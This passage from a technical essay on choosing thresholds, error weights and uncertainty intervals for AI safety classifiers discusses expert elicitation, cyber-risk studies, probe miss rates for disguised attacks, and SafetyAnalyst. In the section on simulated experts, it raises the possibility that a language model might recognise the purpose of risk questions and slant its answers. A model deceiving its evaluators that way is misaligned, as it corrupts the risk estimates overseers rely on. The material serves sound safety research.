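The highest threshold in the table is more than four times the lowest, although both come from the same expert answers. The arithmetic mean of the ratios gives the most influence to the expert who said 1,000. If that expert had said 10,000, the mean would have risen to 2,074 and the threshold would have dropped to 0.0005. Averaging the thresholds instead gives the most influence to the expert who said 20.

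With an odd number of experts, the median gives the same result whether the operators combine ratios or thresholds, and one extreme answer can't move it far. That makes it a good choice for a small panel, but it still depends on who the members are. If an expert who said 500 replaced the one who said 20, the median would double to 200 and the threshold would fall to 0.005.

The operators should find out why the experts' answers differ before combining them. The expert who said 1,000 may have been thinking of nerve agents, while the one who said 20 may have been thinking of household bleach. A discussion would reveal this, and the operators could then ask about each harm separately.

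The experts may still disagree once they have the same harm in mind and accept the same facts. An average of factual estimates is often better than a typical individual estimate because some of the errors cancel out. Differences in values aren't errors, so averaging the experts' values produces a compromise, much like a vote. The operators can adopt that average, but they should present it as a compromise and report the range from 20 to 1,000 with it.

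For the invented system, the choice of method does not change which of the three candidate thresholds is best. Every combined value in the table, and four of the five individual answers, fall between about 30 and 1,300, where the system's flagging threshold of 0.70 is best. The operators could have saved the panel some work by asking only whether the ratio was in that range.

### Expert estimates of AI risk

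Researchers have already used these protocols to estimate risks from AI. In March 2025, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues applied IDEA to one step of a cyberattack on a large company (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*). They asked experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating and deploying malware, and told them that professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% without AI.

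The experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest task and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if they had a language model that could solve that task but nothing harder. The experts had seven and a half minutes to make an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. They put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

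The panel was small: 11 of the 20 people invited accepted, and seven answered every question. The researchers removed answers from two experts who had misread the question. The experts worked in two groups, which came to different conclusions. For the fourth task, the final estimates were 55% to 60% in one group and 33% in the other. The group with the higher estimates argued that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from a capable model, while the other argued that real malware development is messier than an exercise.

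Discussion seems to have moved people's estimates closer to those of their own group. One expert in the first group moved from 40% to 55% on that task, close to the other two at 60%. An average across the groups would be about 48%, which nobody believed. Operators who can recruit enough people should consider running two groups, because a single group might have hidden this disagreement.

The December 2025 study of AI-assisted cyberattacks was more ambitious. Murray and colleagues built models of nine kinds of attack and used human experts for one of them, ransomware against small businesses. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. The ransomware model had ten factors, including the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per attack. Each expert had to estimate every factor at five levels of AI ability, giving a range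 and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. They did this twice, with a workshop in between.

To combine the answers, the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly picked one expert at random and drew a value for every factor from that expert's answers. The result therefore reflects the experts' disagreement, which averaging would have hidden.

The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average, as people who take disagreement seriously might. The correlation was 0.80 for one expert but only 0.08 for another. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the value without AI. The researchers advise against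 using their exact numbers for decisions.

The largest of these studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), was a three-round Delphi study of 24 kinds of risk. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 79% of whom completed every round. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming no new safeguards, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For dangerous AI capabilities it was 21.5%, falling to 12% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective measures.

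Value judgements entered this study through its definitions. An outcome was catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or less tangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. If the first two thresholds are taken literally as equal, one death is equivalent to $100,000 in losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms within a level might not be equivalent. They also report that experts' disagreements about who is vulnerable to a risk were mostly about facts, while their disagreements about who is responsible for it were mostly about values.

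None of these studies estimates a classifier's threshold. The ransomware model assumes that attackers have full use of an AI system's dangerous abilities, while a threshold depends on how much harm one more missed exchange would add. Operators could still use the same question format, but instead of a hacking exercise, they could show experts the kind of answer that the classifier might miss and ask how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success.

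The practice of breaking a risk into factors would carry over too. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate expected harm for each type of attack as

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from a success. They apply this to the levels of AI capability at which companies promise stronger safeguards, which they say companies have set ad hoc and with limited justification. Their own inputs for cyberattacks are the researchers' judgements, and they label them as illustrations that estimates from an IDEA panel, among other evidence, should replace. An operator who has to launch before convening a panel could label its cost ratio in the same way.

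### A cut-off from doctors' own scores

Another approach is to observe what experts do instead of asking them for a number. Zheng and colleagues based the cut-off of 10 out of 30 criteria in ClinConsensus, their benchmark for medical chatbots, on the average for doctors' own answers. This is similar to how examiners set a pass mark from the performance of a reference group.

This gives the cut-off an origin that anyone can check, but a different summary of the same data would have given a different one. The median was 9, so at least half of the doctors' answers fell short of the cut-off. The middle half of the scores ran from 6 to 14. The choice matters because an answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria gets no credit. When Zheng and colleagues tested 11 language models on 2,500 cases, 2,608 answers, or about 9%, met 8 or 9 criteria.

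The standard also depends on the reference group. Of the 135 doctors who wrote or scored the answers, 80 were residents, who are still in specialist training. A panel of senior specialists might have set a higher standard. The researchers also used the same cut-off for easy and difficult cases to keep scores comparable, although specialists might reasonably expect more of an answer to an easy question.

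Above all, an average shows what doctors usually write, not what a patient needs. Zheng and colleagues state that 10 is not a universal threshold for clinical safety. The same limitation would apply if the invented system's operators asked experienced reviewers to decide which of 1,000 exchanges to block, then chose the threshold that best matched those decisions. The threshold would reflect how cautious the reviewers were, and the operators would still need a reason to think that was cautious enough.

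### How far to trust the numbers

Most experts on AI risk have not had their predictions checked against outcomes. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panelists were specialists rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to join such a study. Saeri and colleagues add that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. This gives some reassurance about using the results to set priorities, but it is little help in setting a threshold, because a tenfold change in the cost ratio can move the threshold from 1% to 0.1%.

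Forecasters could replace the specialists, but they may lack the technical knowledge. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who thought that good estimates require deep knowledge of both the subject and AI. Few people have both, and the ransomware study shows how few of those will give up weeks of their time. The experts did not settle whether forecasters could judge, for instance, how much a language model helps with one step of a cyberattack. An operator might do best with a mixed panel in which specialists explain the mechanism and forecasters challenge the numbers.

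Anchoring is easier to reduce. In the malware pilot, experts saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said they had felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. The 25% starting figure may also have kept the early estimates low. Organisers can shuffle the tasks. They can also give experts less information, but this can make the question ambiguous. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of future safeguards short so that experts wouldn't fix on a number, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies.

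A precise result can also give a false impression of knowledge. Saeri and colleagues' 21.5% has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval reflects only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. Such experts as a group could be much further from the truth. Jackson and colleagues warn that adding detail to a model can strengthen this false impression when the data are poor. For biological risks, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support a number and listed what was missing.

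The best reason to give numbers anyway is that people can dispute them. Murray and colleagues published theirs so that other experts could say exactly where they disagreed, which is hard to do with a phrase such as "significant risk". An operator can get the same benefit from a rough range without claiming three-digit precision.

Measurement is better than expert opinion where it is possible. Jackson and colleagues think experts are used heavily partly because evaluations don't resemble real attacks. They suggest checking parts of a risk model against controlled trials, such as trials that measure how much novices achieve with an AI model's help. Such a trial couldn't measure how many missed exchanges end in injury, but it could test one of the assumptions behind an estimate of that number.

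### Experts simulated by language models

The nine attack models from December 2025 needed thousands of estimates, far more than nine volunteers could supply, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They compared Claude's estimates with the human panel's on the ransomware model and used Claude for the other eight models. One human expert looked through Claude's estimates for implausible values.

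For probabilities, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities, their estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compounded, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. If simulated experts underestimated the damage from a missed exchange by 70%, a cost ratio that should be 100 would become 30, and the threshold would rise from 1% to 3.2%. But the human panel's estimates aren't reliable either, so the lower figures may be closer to the truth.

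The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. This could be real agreement, but one model played all five roles, so their opinions were hardly independent. Their answers were also sometimes inconsistent, estimating that a more capable AI system would help attackers less even though the instructions said it could do everything the weaker system could.

Jackson and colleagues describe a deeper worry that the estimates are circular, because they come from the same kind of system whose risks they are supposed to measure. A more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and slant its answers. Policymakers may also distrust such estimates even if they are accurate. Supporters can reply that human experts are scarce, expensive and biased too, and Jackson and colleagues accept that language models may match or exceed human forecasters in some settings.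 They favour combining human and model estimates, using the same structured process for both, with people overseeing the results.

An operator could give the model and the human panel the same test questions, with known answers that weren't in the model's training data, and compare their errors. The comparison would provide little evidence about rare catastrophes, but it would show whether the model's ranges contain the true answer as often as their stated confidence levels imply.

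A language model can predict how many false blocks a typical user would accept, and an operator could use the prediction to prepare for a real panel. But how many to accept is a question of value, and even an accurate prediction doesn't give users a say in it. Users who object to the threshold could fairly complain that nobody had asked them.

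## Choosing weights for signals, harms and errors

A cost ratio compares one miss with one false positive, but most operators have more to compare. They may combine two classifiers, guard against both insults and weapons, and worry more about blocking ordinary users than about blocking security researchers. Each comparison needs a weight, and the evidence that could support that weight depends on whether it applies to a signal, a harm or an error.

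| Weight on | Example | What it should reflect | Where support can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal | 0.4 for the cheap classifier's score and 0.6 for the costly one's | How much the signal helps to predict harm | Labelled examples |
| A harm | One missed weapons request counts as much as 500 missed insults | How bad each harm is | Value judgements, informed by facts about consequences |
| An error rate | One percentage point of false positives counts as much as ten points of misses | How bad each error is and how many chances there are to make it | A cost ratio and a base rate |

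Suppose a classifier gives an exchange a 2% chance of helping someone build a weapon and a 30% chance of containing an insult. With weights of 500 for the weapon harm and 1 for the insult, the expected harm is 0.02 × 500 + 0.30 × 1 = 10.3, nearly all of it from the weapon harm. Better labels could correct the probabilities but not the weights.

Weighting harms differently has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each. If a missed insult is as bad as 5 false positives and a missed weapons request is as bad as 2,500, the thresholds on calibrated scores are about 17% for insults and 0.04% for weapons requests.

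### The error weights in the Gemini probe paper

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* is unusual in publishing its error weights along with some reasons for them. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data:

$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{50\,f_{\text{ordinary}} + 2\,f_{\text{security}} + 5\,m}{57}$$

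Here *f*<sub>ordinary</sub> is the false positive rate on ordinary prompts, *f*<sub>security</sub> is the false positive rate on harmless questions about security, and *m* is the share of attacks that the probe misses.

The researchers explain that they want almost never to flag an ordinary prompt but can accept occasionally flagging a security question. They also say that the weights reflect how rare "true negatives" are. They must have meant attacks, because a true negative is a harmless prompt that the probe lets through, which is the most common outcome. These reasons support the order of the weights but don't explain why the largest is 50 rather than 20 or 100.

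The weight of 2 on security questions has no effect on the threshold, even though these are the harmless prompts that a probe most easily mistakes for attacks. According to the paper's list of datasets, the validation data contain only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the researchers were in effect minimising 50*f*<sub>ordinary</sub> + 5*m*. An appendix gives validation counts for several more datasets, but none of them consists of security questions. The weight of 2 affects only the weighted error on the test data, which the researchers use to rank classifiers.

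### Translating error weights into costs

If attacks are rare enough, weighting the false positive rate by 50 and the miss rate by 5 makes a single miss count more than a single false positive, even though the first weight is ten times the second. This is because the weights multiply rates, and one percentage point of harmless traffic is far more prompts than one percentage point of attacks.

Each weight stands for the cost of an error multiplied by the share of traffic in which that error can happen. With π for the base rate, the ROC slope rule therefore gives an implied cost ratio, *k*, of

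$$k = \frac{\text{weight on misses}}{\text{weight on false positives}} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The paper doesn't give a base rate, so the table shows the implied cost ratio for several possible rates. The last column uses a weight of 1 on misses, the first weight the researchers tried.

| Assumed base rate | Cost ratio with weights of 5 and 50 | Cost ratio with weights of 1 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
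| 1 in 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

If 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the final weights make a miss about 1,000 times as bad as a false positive. That may well be reasonable for cyberattacks, but a reader who sees only the weights "5 and 50" can't judge whether it is. The implied ratio also changes with the base rate. If attacks became ten times rarer and the weights stayed the same, each miss would count ten times as much relative to a false positive. An operator can avoid this by recording the base rate and how many times worse a miss is than a false positive, then calculating the weights from them.

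The weight on security questions should also reflect both how common these questions are and how bad it is to flag one. If they make up 1% of harmless traffic, a weight of 2 on security questions and 50 on ordinary prompts implies that flagging a security question is about four times as bad as flagging an ordinary prompt. If they make up 10%, it is about a third as bad. At 3.8%, the two are equally bad. The researchers' stated view that some false positives on security questions are acceptable fits a weight of 2 best if such questions are fairly common.

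### Changing one weight from 1 to 5

An appendix to the Gemini paper reports results for the earlier weight of 1 on misses. Its table compares the two weights for the probe the researchers selected for further experiments.

| Test set | Weight of 1 on misses | Weight of 5 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.21% flagged | 0.7% flagged |
| Security questions chosen by experts | 2.01% flagged | 6.71% flagged |
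| Short attacks | 16.71% missed | 8.58% missed |
| Synthetic conversations that turn malicious | 39.38% missed | 26.25% missed |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 69.61% missed | 42.46% missed |

The columns may differ in more than the threshold, because the new weight could also have changed which of the probe's 100 trained copies the researchers kept.

On a million prompts a day, including 100 short attacks, the change would catch about 8 more attacks and flag about 4,900 more ordinary prompts, or roughly 600 more false positives for each additional attack caught. The trade is worthwhile if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, but not if it is 200 times as bad. The flag rate on security questions also more than tripled, and the choice of threshold did not penalize that increase.

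The researchers changed the weight of 1 once, because it seemed to produce "extremely high false negative rates". They had also tried hard limits on false positive rates, but found the sudden jumps in the results confusing. It is legitimate to revise a weight after seeing its consequences, because people often discover what they are willing to accept only when they see, for example, that a probe misses 70% of some kind of attack. But the researchers don't say what false negative rate would have been low enough, so they give no reason to prefer 5 to 3 or 10.

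Revising weights after seeing results also lets researchers favour their own method, though that doesn't seem to have happened here. The selected probe fell from second place to sixth, although one of the classifiers above it was absent from the earlier ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model that the researchers prompted to act as a classifier, rose from eighth place to first. Flash gives a yes-or-no answer and has no threshold to adjust, so its error rates didn't change. It rose because it misses relatively few attacks and the new weights count misses more heavily. The paper's error bars are wide enough that small gaps in either ranking mean little.

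The ranking also depends on how errors are averaged across datasets. As printed, the paper's formula gives every dataset its own weight, so five attack datasets would have a total weight of 25. The reported results match a different calculation, which averages the datasets within each of the three groups before applying the weights. For the selected probe, this calculation gives a weighted error of about 2.6%, as reported, while the printed formula would give 4.2%. Flash ranks first either way, but Gemini 2.5 Pro would drop from second to fourth under the printed formula.

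Averaging within groups gives each attack dataset a fifth of the weight on misses, whatever share of real attacks it represents. Someone with evidence about which attacks are most common or most damaging could replace the equal shares with weights based on that evidence.

Earlier still, the researchers used another measure to guide an automated search for new probe designs. It multiplied the false positive rate by 200 for ordinary prompts, 40 for very long prompts and 6.7 for security questions, multiplied the false negative rates by 4, and kept only the largest result. These multipliers look like the reciprocals of maximum tolerable error rates of 0.5%, 2.5%, 15% and 25%. If they are, the rates themselves would have been easier to discuss. A measure like this sets no fixed trade-off between false positives and false negatives, because lowering an error rate improves the score only if that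 rate produced the largest result.

### Fitted and equal weights for signals

Signal weights are the easiest to justify with data, because better weights produce better predictions. An analyst can try many combinations of weights on labelled examples and keep the one with the highest recall within the error limit.

To compare combinations of weights fairly, the analyst has to reset the threshold for each one. In the invented system, the exchange about household cleaners scored 0.82 on the classifier that uses less compute and 0.60 on the other. With the flagging threshold at 0.70, the system would block the reply if the first classifier's weight were above about 0.45. But changing the weights also changes how many harmless exchanges score above 0.70, so part of the effect would come from allowing more or fewer false positives.

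Fitting often achieves less than one might expect. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, cite a classic finding by Dawes from 1979 that adding up signals with equal weights often predicts about as well as using the best possible weights. A little algebra shows why. Take two signals with the same spread and a correlation of ρ, and combine them with weights *w* and 1 − *w*. The correlation between this combination and the equally weighted one is

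$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2\left(w^2 + (1-w)^2 + 2\rho\,w(1-w)\right)}}$$

If two standardized signals have a correlation of 0.5, a score that weights them 0.4 and 0.6 has a correlation of 0.993 with their equally weighted average. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 still give 0.945. These scores rank most items in nearly the same order, so they can't differ much in overall accuracy, but they can still disagree about items close to the threshold.

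Equal weights work only if higher values of every signal mean more risk and the signals have similar spreads. If one signal runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, the first barely affects the sum. Giving a useless signal equal weight also adds noise that fitting the weights would have removed.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues built medical checklists in which every item counts for one point, using a language model to propose the items. Over eight tasks, such as predicting death or a long stay in intensive care, the checklists had an average AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression, which fits a weight to each signal. Another method that gives every item one point averaged only 0.62. The methods used different items, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of equal weights, but it suggests that choosing good signals matters more than weighting them precisely.

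A checklist that gives every item one point can still weight some factors more heavily than others. One checklist for patients with cystic fibrosis has four items and treats two points as high risk. It gives one point if a measure of lung function is at or below 50% of the predicted value, and another if it is at or below 30%. A patient at 25% therefore reaches the high-risk threshold on lung function alone. Similarly, a safety classifier that gives one point each to five rules about weapons and one rule about fraud would give weapons more weight than fraud.

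Equal weights need no fitting, so they can't overfit a small set of harmful examples. For safety classifiers, this is a better argument than the doctors' point that people can remember an equally weighted checklist and add it up at the bedside, because software multiplies by 0.55 as easily as by 1. An operator could start with equal weights and change them only if fitted weights do clearly better on fresh data. Anthropic's production weights of 0.55 and 0.45 are so close to equal that this rule would probably have led to 0.5 and 0.5 instead.

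### Weights that experts assign

Experts can assign weights where labels are scarce, but those weights may not match their own priorities or other people's. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 rubrics that human experts had written for grading the work of AI agents. Each rubric lists criteria and assigns points to each one.

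The researchers asked a panel of five whether each criterion was essential to the task, then checked whether the criteria with more points were also the ones that more panel members called essential. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orders matched perfectly, and −1 that they were reversed. The average correlation was 0.195. The correlation was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics for which they could calculate it. In those 10, criteria that fewer panel members called essential tended to carry more points.

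GPT-5.5 played all five panel members, in roles it invented for each task, such as a heart specialist or a compliance officer. A negative correlation therefore shows that human experts and a language model disagree, and the humans may be right. The experts may also have had good reasons to give more points to a criterion that isn't essential, for example because it separates excellent work from adequate work. With only five votes per criterion, some correlations would also be slightly negative by chance.

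Another result depends less on the exact order of the criteria. Aich and colleagues calculated how much of the total score a response could keep if it failed one criterion that most of the panel considered essential and met all the others. The highest such share for each rubric averaged 95%. This happens because points for many minor criteria add up, even when the essential criteria together carry most of the weight, as they did here. A safety score that sums many signals has the same weakness. If evidence of one grave harm should be enough to block a reply, the operator needs a separate rule for it, because reassuring signals can outweigh it in a weighted sum.

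Operators can repeat the check with real people at little expense by asking specialists who did not set the weights to rank the signals or harms without seeing the weights. They can then investigate any large reversals between the specialists' ranking and the order the weights imply.

### Fitting harm weights to labels

Fitting harm weights to labelled examples looks like a way to avoid arguing about values. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, built a classifier that makes these weights visible. A language model considers what could happen if a chatbot answered a prompt. It lists the people affected, the actions that could harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action, rating every effect for likelihood, extent and immediacy. The system then adds up the effects:

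$$\text{harmfulness} = \sum_{\text{effects}} \gamma \times W_{\text{action}} \times W_{\text{likelihood}} \times W_{\text{extent}} \times W_{\text{immediacy}}$$

Benefits count as negative values, and the factor γ discounts benefits and delayed effects. The system has 28 adjustable numbers, including a weight for each of 16 kinds of harmful action. The researchers fitted these numbers to 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset.

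The fitted weights predict labels well. On six sets of benchmark prompts, the classifier's average F1 was 81.2%, compared with 71.7% for WildGuard, the best of the dedicated guards that the researchers could test on all six. But the weights are strange as a measure of how bad different harms are. Defamation has the highest weight, above harm to children. Effects with a low likelihood get almost no weight, and "significant" effects get as much as "major" ones.

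A fitted weight measures how useful a feature is for telling the labels apart. For a harmless question about the causes of the Rwandan genocide, the language model lists violence and extremism among the possible harms. If it does this for many harmless prompts, violence will be a poor clue to the label and will get a low weight, however severe a harm it is. Harm to children may also get a low weight if it overlaps with sexual content or crime, whose weights already raise the score. The 250 harmful prompts average only about 19 for each of the dataset's 13 risk categories, so another sample might well rank the harms differently.

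The near-zero weight on unlikely effects is the most troubling for a system meant to prevent catastrophes. Under the cost formula, a small chance of a mass-casualty attack can justify blocking a reply, but a system with these weights would give that chance almost no weight if the language model rated it "low".

Fitted weights are also limited by the labels they are fitted to. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues describe the weights as measuring the values of "the annotators or LMs" who labelled WildJailbreak, so some of the values may be a language model's. A benefit counts for only 7.6% as much as a comparable harm, and the researchers suspect that the labels undervalue helpfulness. Fitting would carry any such bias into the weights.

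They propose that a developer either adjust the weights to suit a policy, for instance by giving violence more weight in a product for children, or refit them to labels from the community that will use the system. Refitting is more democratic, but it has the same problem as before, because labels of "harmful" or "harmless" don't record how harmful something is. Someone who labels both an insult and a nerve agent recipe "harmful" hasn't indicated how much worse one is than the other. They also accept that adding up harms and benefits won't be enough for safe decisions, since some values may have no common scale.

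The visible weights are still an advantage. In an ordinary guard model, the relative importance of defamation and harm to children is spread over billions of parameters, so nobody would notice if it were odd.

### From unexplained constants to expert comparisons

Unexplained weights have already caused a long dispute in computer security. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and many organisations use it to decide which to fix first. In version 3, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score. On one question, for example, a flaw that attackers can exploit over the internet gets 0.85, while one that requires physical access gets 0.2.

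*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) points out that the specification doesn't explain these values, the formula's other constants, or why it raises one term to the 15th power. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* goes further, arguing that a score can't measure severity meaningfully if its formula has no justification and it doesn't correlate with which flaws attackers exploit.

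The constants in the CVSS formula came from fitting it to people's severity ratings. In 2014 and 2015, members of the group that maintains CVSS sorted a set of real flaws into five levels of severity. Contracted mathematicians then looked for a formula that would put each flaw's score in the range for its level. They couldn't find one that fitted perfectly, so the specification allows a deviation of up to 0.5 points. The exponent of 15 presumably improved the fit. The group didn't publish enough information for anyone else to repeat the exercise.

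Mell and colleagues ran a repeatable test of the formula. They took 66 types of flaw, which cover 90% of those in the US national database, and had 12 experts from the group compare them in pairs. The experts judged whether one type was much more severe than the other, more severe or equally severe. The researchers merged the 12 sets of answers by a voting procedure and looked for scores that were consistent with the resulting order. The official scores differed from the closest such set by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

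This is a reasonable justification for a formula that nobody can explain, since it shows that the formula reproduces the judgements it was meant to reproduce. But the test is lenient, because many sets of scores would respect the same order and the researchers measured the distance to the nearest one. The experts also came from the group responsible for the formula, so their agreement with it can't show that their view of severity is right. The study also doesn't answer the complaint about flaws that attackers exploit. Part of that complaint is about how people use the score, however, since the *CVSS v40 user guide* (2023) stresses that the base score measures severity, not risk.

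The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) released version 4 in November 2023, according to its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). The designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, asked experts to compare examples from the groups, and used the comparisons to calculate an order from least to most severe. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* describes the result as a lookup table. The order still depends on expert opinion, but a critic can dispute the claim that one specific flaw is worse than another far more easily than the choice of 15 as an exponent.

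An operator could set harm weights the same way, by writing short descriptions of specific misses and asking a panel which of two is worse. These comparisons are easier to make than numerical estimates, but they only rank the misses. A panel might agree that missing a weapons request is worse than missing a scam, and that missing a scam is worse than missing an insult, without settling whether missing the weapons request is 10 or 10,000 times as bad as missing the insult.

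To get ratios, the operator has to ask the panel how many instances of the lesser harm would be as bad as one instance of the greater. Suppose the panel considers one weapons request as bad as 50 scams and one scam as bad as 10 insults. One weapons request should then be as bad as 500 insults. If the panel answers 5,000 when asked directly, at least one of its three answers is wrong, and the members should discuss them again before anyone sets the weights.

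## Reporting a value with its reasons and uncertainty

Once an operator has chosen a threshold, other people need to know how firm the number is. Suppose the invented system's operators report "0.70, with a false positive rate of 0.1%". Four things about that statement remain uncertain:

| What is uncertain | Question | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | Would another calibration set have given a different value? | An interval |
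| Its error rates | How far might the true rates be from the measured ones? | An interval |
| The costs and weights behind it | Would better facts or different values have led to another choice? | A range for the facts, a separate scenario for each set of values |
| The data | Do the labelled examples resemble real traffic? | Words, and results on deliberately different data |

An interval shows how much a result might change if someone drew another sample in the same way. Labelling more examples of the same kind narrows it, but doesn't show how bad a miss is or whether the examples came from the right traffic. If they came from the wrong traffic, an operator with a million labelled exchanges could report a very narrow interval around an error rate that differs from the one its users experience.

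### The tenth-highest score

Suppose the operators want a false positive rate of 0.1%. They score 10,000 harmless examples and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, 0.70, so that the system flags 10 of them. Another 10,000 examples would give a different threshold.

If the examples are independent and no two scores are equal, the true false positive rate *f* of such a threshold follows a known distribution, whatever the classifier. For the *k*th-highest score of *n* examples,

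$$f \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n + 1 - k)$$

With *k* = 10 and *n* = 10,000, the distribution has an average of 0.1%, and its middle 95% runs from about 0.05% to 0.17%. On the invented system's traffic, that range is about 480 to 1,710 false positives a day.

| Harmless examples | Threshold set at | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Highest score | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 10,000 | Tenth-highest score | 0.05% to 0.17% |
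| 100,000 | 100th-highest score | 0.08% to 0.12% |

The relative width of the range depends almost entirely on how many examples score at or above the threshold. Only ten of the 10,000 examples in this set do.

The operators can also give an interval for the threshold. With about 95% confidence, the score that exactly 0.1% of harmless traffic would reach lies between the 18th-highest and the fifth-highest scores in the sample. In the invented system, those might be 0.65 and 0.76, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.71 isn't worth much debate.

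Once the operators have chosen a threshold of 0.70, they can measure its error rates on fresh examples. If the classifier flags 100 of another 100,000 harmless exchanges, an exact binomial interval for the false positive rate runs from 0.08% to 0.12%. Recall is usually much less certain. If the classifier catches 180 of 200 attacks, the interval for recall is 85% to 94%, assuming the attacks are independent. If the attacks are 50 tricks with four variants each, and the variants of a trick always succeed or fail together, the evidence amounts to 45 catches out of 50, and the interval widens to 78% to 97%.

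### The bootstrap

Few rules for choosing a threshold have such a convenient formula. If the operators choose the weights and the threshold together, for example, they can use the bootstrap, which Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, describe as machine learning's most common way to estimate uncertainty from test data. To apply it to a threshold, an analyst would:

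1. Draw a new set of the same size from the calibration set at random, putting each example back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Repeat the whole procedure on the new set, including the choice of weights, and record the resulting threshold.
3. Do this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the recorded thresholds.

Refitting the weights thousands of times in step 2 is slow, but an interval computed with the original weights leaves out the uncertainty that comes from fitting them.

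The bootstrap works badly when one extreme example determines the result. If the threshold is the highest score of any harmless example, about 63% of the resampled sets will contain that example and give the same threshold, and none can give a higher one. The bootstrap also fails when there are no errors to resample. If a classifier catches all 50 known attacks, it will catch every attack in every resampled set, so the bootstrap interval for the miss rate runs from zero to zero, while the exact binomial upper bound is 5.8%.

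Uncertainty estimates also need to account for related examples. In *MARS*, a study of language models that judge whether program files are malicious, Choi (2026) sorted 1,195 files into 1,001 groups of near-duplicates and resampled whole groups. Resampling individual files would have treated near-copies as independent evidence.

Choi used these groups to compare two methods. One asks the model for a verdict directly, and the other asks it to list suspicious behaviours and then adds up points for them. For one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the direct method was right on 89.8% of files (interval 87.9% to 91.4%) and the points method on 86.1% (84.0% to 87.9%). Both methods judged the same files, and the interval for the difference between them was 1.6 to 6.0 percentage points, which excludes zero. A reader who saw only the two separate intervals, which meet at 87.9%, might conclude that the methods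 are about equally good. Operators who compare two thresholds should likewise calculate the difference on the same examples.

Resampling the results of one run also can't show whether a second run would give the same results. Choi ran 59 files through three models ten times each. With the points method, about a third of the Windows files got an alert on some runs and not on others.

### Error bars in the Gemini probe paper

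*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses validation data to select the best of 100 trained copies of each probe. Its error bars for probes show how much the test error might change if another 100 copies were trained and the best one selected again.

The ordinary bootstrap fails here because the copy with the best validation result would appear in 63% of the resamples. The researchers therefore fitted a smooth distribution to the 100 pairs of validation and test results. They drew 100 artificial pairs from it, recorded the test result of the pair with the best validation result, and repeated this 20,000 times. Some of the resulting error bars lie almost entirely below the reported error. In those cases, the copy they kept did unusually badly on the test data, and retraining would probably give a better one.

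The researchers ran the prompted language models only once, with randomness turned off, so there was no training to vary. Their error bars for these models reflect the size of the test sets instead. For test group *g*, with weight *w*<sub>g</sub>, error rate *p*<sub>g</sub> and *n*<sub>g</sub> examples,

$$\text{variance of the weighted error} = \sum_g \left(\frac{w_g}{\sum w}\right)^2 \frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g}$$

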